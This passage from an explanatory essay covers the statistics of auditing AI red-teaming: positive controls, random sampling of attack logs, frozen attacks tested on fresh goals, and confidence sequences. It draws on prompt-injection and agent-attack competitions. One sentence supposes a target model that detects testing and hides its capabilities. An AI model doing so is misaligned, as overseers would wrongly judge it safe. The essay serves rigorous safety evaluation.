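One failure of the procedure in the top row is stronger evidence than five failures of the one below it, even though both succeed against 90% of unsafe models. If a procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is not evidence that the model is safe. An attack success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Kaur calculates that with a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean responses to get the same 3.17 bits of evidence on whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

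To measure q₁, the auditor needs a positive control, a reference model that can definitely produce the harm. Without one, a failed campaign may only show that the attackers were weak. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models attacked the same vulnerable computer system. Full success rates ranged from 25% for the weakest attacker to 85% for the strongest. If a secure system would never let either attacker in, a failed run by the strongest would provide 2.7 bits of evidence that a system was secure, while a failed run by the weakest would provide only 0.4 bits.

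The control also needs enough campaigns. If 18 of 20 campaigns succeeded against the reference model, the estimate of q₁ would be 90%, but its 95% interval would run from 68% to 99%. If q₁ were 68% and q₀ were 10%, a failed campaign would provide 1.5 bits, compared with 3.17 if q₁ were 90%.

Measuring q₀ is harder, because the auditor needs models known to be acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀ when there is no estimate, which gives a cautious figure for the evidence. The positive control can also mislead if the target model detects that it is being tested and hides its capabilities. The attack would then be less likely to expose the target than to expose the reference model, so its failure would be weaker evidence of safety than the formula indicates.

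### Designs that restore valid sampling

Once the attacks are over, the log of attempts is a fixed pool, and an auditor can sample it with any of the methods described earlier. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate of 3.2% therefore includes 203,954 unjudged attempts as failures. Reviewers could check this assumption by reading 2,995 of them, chosen at random. If they found no successes, the 95% upper bound on missed successes would be about 200, too few to change the rate much.

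The result would describe only that log. Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading their rates as measures of security in real deployments, because participants spread their effort unevenly. One of their confidence intervals, 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use software tools, is about as narrow as 90,000 independent attempts would give. That is too narrow for a claim about new attackers, because each participant made 585 attempts on average. Even a correlation of 0.01 between one person's attempts would make the variance almost seven times as large (the design effect).

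If the auditor wants to know how well a particular attack works, the attackers can develop it on one set of goals, freeze it, and test it on others. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did this with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing attacks on a random subset of tasks and testing them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

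Fresh goals matter because picking the best of many attacks overstates its success rate. Suppose attackers try 20 attacks on the same 50 goals, and each attack has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the best attack will have a measured success rate of about 18.5% on average. On fresh goals, its expected rate is 10%. The goals stay fresh only until the attackers use the results to improve the attack. Testing a frozen attack also gives little information about what a new attack would achieve. Before CAISI's exercise, the best available figure for that model was 11%.

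To support a claim about adaptive attackers, the auditor can sample whole campaigns, fixing each campaign's budget, drawing its goal and operator at random from a defined list, and recording one result per campaign. Ordinary intervals then apply to the campaign success rate. If the auditor wants to stop early, each campaign counts as one bet, like the groups of responses in the previous section. The drawback is that each label requires a whole campaign.

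An automated attacker can also adapt within a fixed pool of prompts, as long as it chooses prompts at random and records the probability of drawing each one. Suppose a pool has 10,000 attack prompts, of which 100 look promising. The attacker makes half of its draws from the promising prompts and half from the whole pool. If 60 of the promising prompts and 40 of the others succeed, the true rate is 1%, but about 30.5% of the draws will succeed.

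The weighting described earlier corrects this. Compared with a simple random sample, a promising prompt is 50.5 times as likely to be drawn, so a success there counts as about 0.02. Any other prompt is half as likely to be drawn, so a success there counts as 2. With failures counted as 0, the expected average over all draws is 1%, the true rate.

The program can change its list of promising prompts after every draw. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives confidence sequences for data from experiments that adapt this way. *CELEUS* does the same for a fixed pool, but also requires that the model and the verdict on each output not change. The program can't add new prompts to the pool halfway through, and a human attacker couldn't state the probability of choosing each prompt.

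### What a confidence sequence still covers

Without recorded probabilities, a confidence sequence can still make a valid statement about the attempts made so far. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove this for observations that need not be independent or share a common average. Let mᵢ be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds, given everything that happened before it. After *t* attempts, the sequence covers

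average success probability = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ)/t.

The harmful-output rate changes as the attacker learns. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts that each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful output, then finds a weakness and makes 500 more with a 40% chance each, the average across all 1,500 attempts is 13.4%. That figure is far too high for the first 1,000 attempts and far too low for the next one.

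The rule of three also holds in this form. The chance of a clean run is (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₜ), and for a given average this product is largest when all the chances are equal. So after 2,995 clean attempts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that their average chance of success was below 0.1%. Howard and colleagues' general-purpose formula for a two-sided interval would require about 14,900 clean attempts for the same bound, because it covers any outcome between 0 and 1 and doesn't take into account how rare success is.

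This explains why the sequential test in the previous section failed when responses were grouped. Only the first response to each prompt was uncertain, so the labelled outputs had an average chance of being harmful of 0.01%. The test's result was correct for that average, but the auditor wanted the rate for the whole pool, which was 0.1%.

*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) extends the idea from averages to whole distributions. If reviewers rated harm from 0 to 10, an auditor could simultaneously bound the chance of exceeding each severity level, again averaged over the attempts made. None of these guarantees covers attacks discovered later.

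### Finding failures or measuring rates

Many red-teamers would reply that their job is to find failures, not to measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and exclude red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism. An attacker who wants to show that a model can produce a particular harm may search in any way, stop at any time and report only the successes. The four assumptions don't matter here because the attacker claims only that at least one failure exists.

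Confirming such a failure takes very few human labels. Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the harm by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that isn't real. If ε is 1%, the odds increase by a factor of 100. A clean test barely changes the odds if the harm would be very rare even in a model capable of it.

Proof that a failure exists can't rank models that all have failures. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers succeeded at least once against every model in the competition, but that the number of successes differed sharply between models. Using those differences to choose a model means relying on rates, which requires comparable attacks and judges.

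A failed search also cannot prove that no failure exists. Willison (2026) warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed after 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%, and it would apply only to the attacks tested.

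An auditor should therefore decide on the claim before choosing the attackers, the goals and the outputs to label.

| Audit claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can produce this harm | One confirmed example, found by any means |
| A certain share of the attempts in this log succeeded | A random sample of the log |
| This attack works on a certain share of goals | A frozen attack and a random sample of fresh goals |
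| An attacker with this budget has a certain chance of success | Independent campaigns with that budget |
| One model is harder to attack than another | The same threat model for both, and the judge's error rates on each |
| A failed campaign is evidence of safety | The procedure's success rates against unsafe and safe models |
| This harm is rare in ordinary use | A random sample of ordinary outputs |

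Red-teaming and rate estimation can support each other. If red-teamers discover a new type of failure, the auditor can adjust the judge to look for it and rescore a pool of ordinary conversations. The auditor then puts the newly flagged conversations in their own stratum and draws a fresh random sample from every stratum to estimate how often the failure occurs when nobody is attacking the model.
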